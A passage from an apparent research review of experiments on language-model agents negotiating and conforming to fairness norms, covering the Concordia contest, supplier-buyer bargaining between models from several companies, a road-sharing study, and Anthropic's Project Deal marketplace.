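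In "visitor" scenarios, an agent joined a group in which most members followed a different strategy, so it had to recognise and adopt the group's norms. In "resident" scenarios, most members followed the agent's own strategy, which tested whether cooperation survived when outsiders joined.

Across all scenarios, agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five clearly beat a baseline called the rational agent. Requiring negotiation lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points, as did requiring agents to follow a convention. The small model may partly explain the low scores. Several participants said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios.

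Concordia comes closer than the other experiments to testing conformity, but it does not test whether agents conform on reasonable terms. Its score is based on how many players choose actions the designers labelled cooperative. This avoids comparing one player's gains with another's, but an agent could score highly by accepting whatever split the group preferred.

Models may also concede whether or not their partner does. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), participants foraged along nine steps from safe to risky, first alone and then with a partner. Both people and language-model agents moved toward their partner's preferred level of risk. People also responded to their partner's latest move, but the models showed no detectable reciprocity. In a negotiation, an agent like this might concede as much to a stubborn partner as to a flexible one, which would leave it open to the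 extortion described in "Adapting to a partner without being exploited".

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba against each other in 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a buyer who knew more about customer demand. The agents agreed in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the possible gain before counting the cost of delay. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark.

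When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers received an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the strongest models from different companies negotiated with each other, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Google's model got 67% of the gain as a buyer and 48% as a seller.

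These differences resemble the conventions that separately trained agents learned in Stastny and colleagues' experiments, but the differences rarely prevented a deal. This is probably because the language models could make new offers over several rounds, so one side could concede.

The typical split between one company's models may not reflect a fairness standard. Qwen sellers received 30% on average with Qwen buyers, and the strongest Qwen model received 27% when selling to other companies' models. This suggests that Qwen sellers conceded a lot to any buyer, rather than applying a standard that favors buyers. The comparison is rough, because the buyer's share ranged from 53% to 91% among the Qwen models. A model applying a pro-buyer standard would offer a large share when selling and demand one when buying.

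As a basic measure of vulnerability, Liang and Xu also recorded how often negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side. The rate was 19.2% among the weakest models, 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for the strongest ones. However, an agent can avoid a loss and still give away nearly all the profit.

### Telling only one side to be fair

Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Sharing the Road*, gave the two sides different objectives. Two Gemma 3 12B agents, one representing self-driving vehicles and the other human-driven ones, bargained over how to divide the width of a road. In each of up to five rounds, both agents publicly claimed a share. They had a deal as soon as the claims added up to 1 or less, and any unclaimed road stayed unused. Each round of delay reduced the value of a deal by 10%. If they never agreed, each side got a share proportional to its traffic, reduced as if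 they had settled in the last round.

Aggressive agents were instructed to get as much road as possible, and fair agents to reach a division that was fair to both sides. In half the trials, the agents received general information about traffic, including that human drivers react more slowly and need more space. The table shows how often the agents agreed, with 135 trials per condition and 1,080 in total.

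| Which side is told to be fair | Agreement with traffic information | Agreement without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31.9% | 29.6% |
| Human-driven only | 54.8% | 70.4% |
| Self-driving only | 83.7% | 85.9% |
| Both | 99.3% | Nearly all |

With traffic information, making only the self-driving side fair led to agreement 29 percentage points more often than making only the human-driven side fair. Without it, the difference was 16 points. The human-driven side's agent used the information to claim more as fair, citing slower reactions and larger safety gaps. Its larger claim left less for an aggressive partner to claim.

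The wording of the instructions may account for some of the remaining difference. When only the human-driven side was fair, its opponent had instructions to get as much road as possible "even if this harms" human-driven vehicles. When only the self-driving side was fair, its opponent's instructions mentioned reducing the self-driving side's share of the road instead of harming that side. The prompts also described the two aggressive agents slightly differently. Using identical wording for both would show how much the role itself matters.

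Most of this experiment tests conflicting instructions rather than conflicting norms. An aggressive agent is told to take as much as it can, so it has no fairness standard for its partner to infer. When a fair agent meets an aggressive one, the agreement rate mainly shows whether the fair agent leaves its partner enough road. A high rate could mean that the fair agent found a reasonable compromise or that it gave most of the road away.

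*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) has the same limitation, because its experiment did not pair agents that had different ideas of fairness. The agents played ultimatum games with instructions to be fair, greedy or selfless. Two fair agents always agreed, and two greedy agents agreed 93.7% of the time.

In Zhou and colleagues' study, two fair agents could have a real disagreement about norms because the instructions never defined fairness. In one such trial, self-driving traffic was twice as dense as human-driven traffic. The self-driving agent cited its heavier traffic and claimed 0.70 of the road, while the human-driven agent emphasised safety and claimed 0.40. They lowered their claims and settled in the third round, when the deal was worth 81% of its first-round value. But the self-driving agent had privately set itself a target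 of 0.65, so part of its opening claim was tactical.

Pairs of fair agents agreed in 134 of 135 trials with traffic information. But in 36 of those deals they left at least a fifth of the road unclaimed, because both sides had conceded too much. Both agents also ran on the same model, which probably made their ideas of fairness more alike than those of models from two different companies.

A closer test would give each agent an explicit standard and no instruction to be aggressive. Suppose self-driving traffic is again twice as dense as human-driven traffic. If the self-driving agent thinks shares should be proportional to traffic, it claims two thirds of the road. If the human-driven agent thinks equal shares are fair, it claims half, and the claims exceed the road by a sixth. If the agents swap standards, the self-driving one claims half and the human-driven one claims a third, so they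 agree at once but leave a sixth of the road unused. Swapping standards made a similar difference to Stastny and colleagues' agents in the asymmetric Coin Game. Testing both arrangements would show whether models can recognise the other agent's standard and find a compromise between the two.

An agreement rate also may not show who gained when agents failed to agree. In one trial between two aggressive agents, self-driving traffic had a density of 0.7 and human-driven traffic 0.2. Over five rounds, the self-driving agent lowered its claim from 0.85 to 0.65, while the human-driven agent raised its claim from 0.30 to 0.50. The total stayed at 1.15, so they never agreed. The fallback then gave the self-driving side 0.78 of the road, more than its final claim, and the human-driven side 0.22. The human-driven agent could have had 0.35 in the last round by lowering its claim.

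Tough words do not always go with tough offers. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) examines the exchanges in 1,080 negotiations. After a partner pushed hard, agents more often lowered their claims in negotiations that ended in agreement, sometimes while continuing to argue, and more often raised them in negotiations that broke down. A partner that paid attention only to the messages could mistake an agent that was giving way for one that was holding firm.

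### Bargaining for real people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models trade personal belongings on their behalf. In December 2025, a model interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then traded for a week without asking the employees for approval. In the market whose deals counted, the agents agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

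Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time to compare models. In two of the four versions, Claude Opus 4.5 bargained for everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus got an average of $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were substantial relative to the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38 in another version.

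Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale once the analysis accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. In the road-sharing results, by contrast, instructions strongly affected whether agents agreed. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the patience levels set in the prompts explained 90% of the variation that the experimental design produced in how agents divided the gains. A general instruction to be tough may matter less than concrete information about prices or how much agents lose by waiting.

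Project Deal measured whether people considered the deals fair, but not whether the agents had identified anyone's fairness standard. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. They could compare results from all four markets, whereas someone using such an agent in an ordinary market would see only one and would be even less likely to notice that a better negotiator could have got them a better price.
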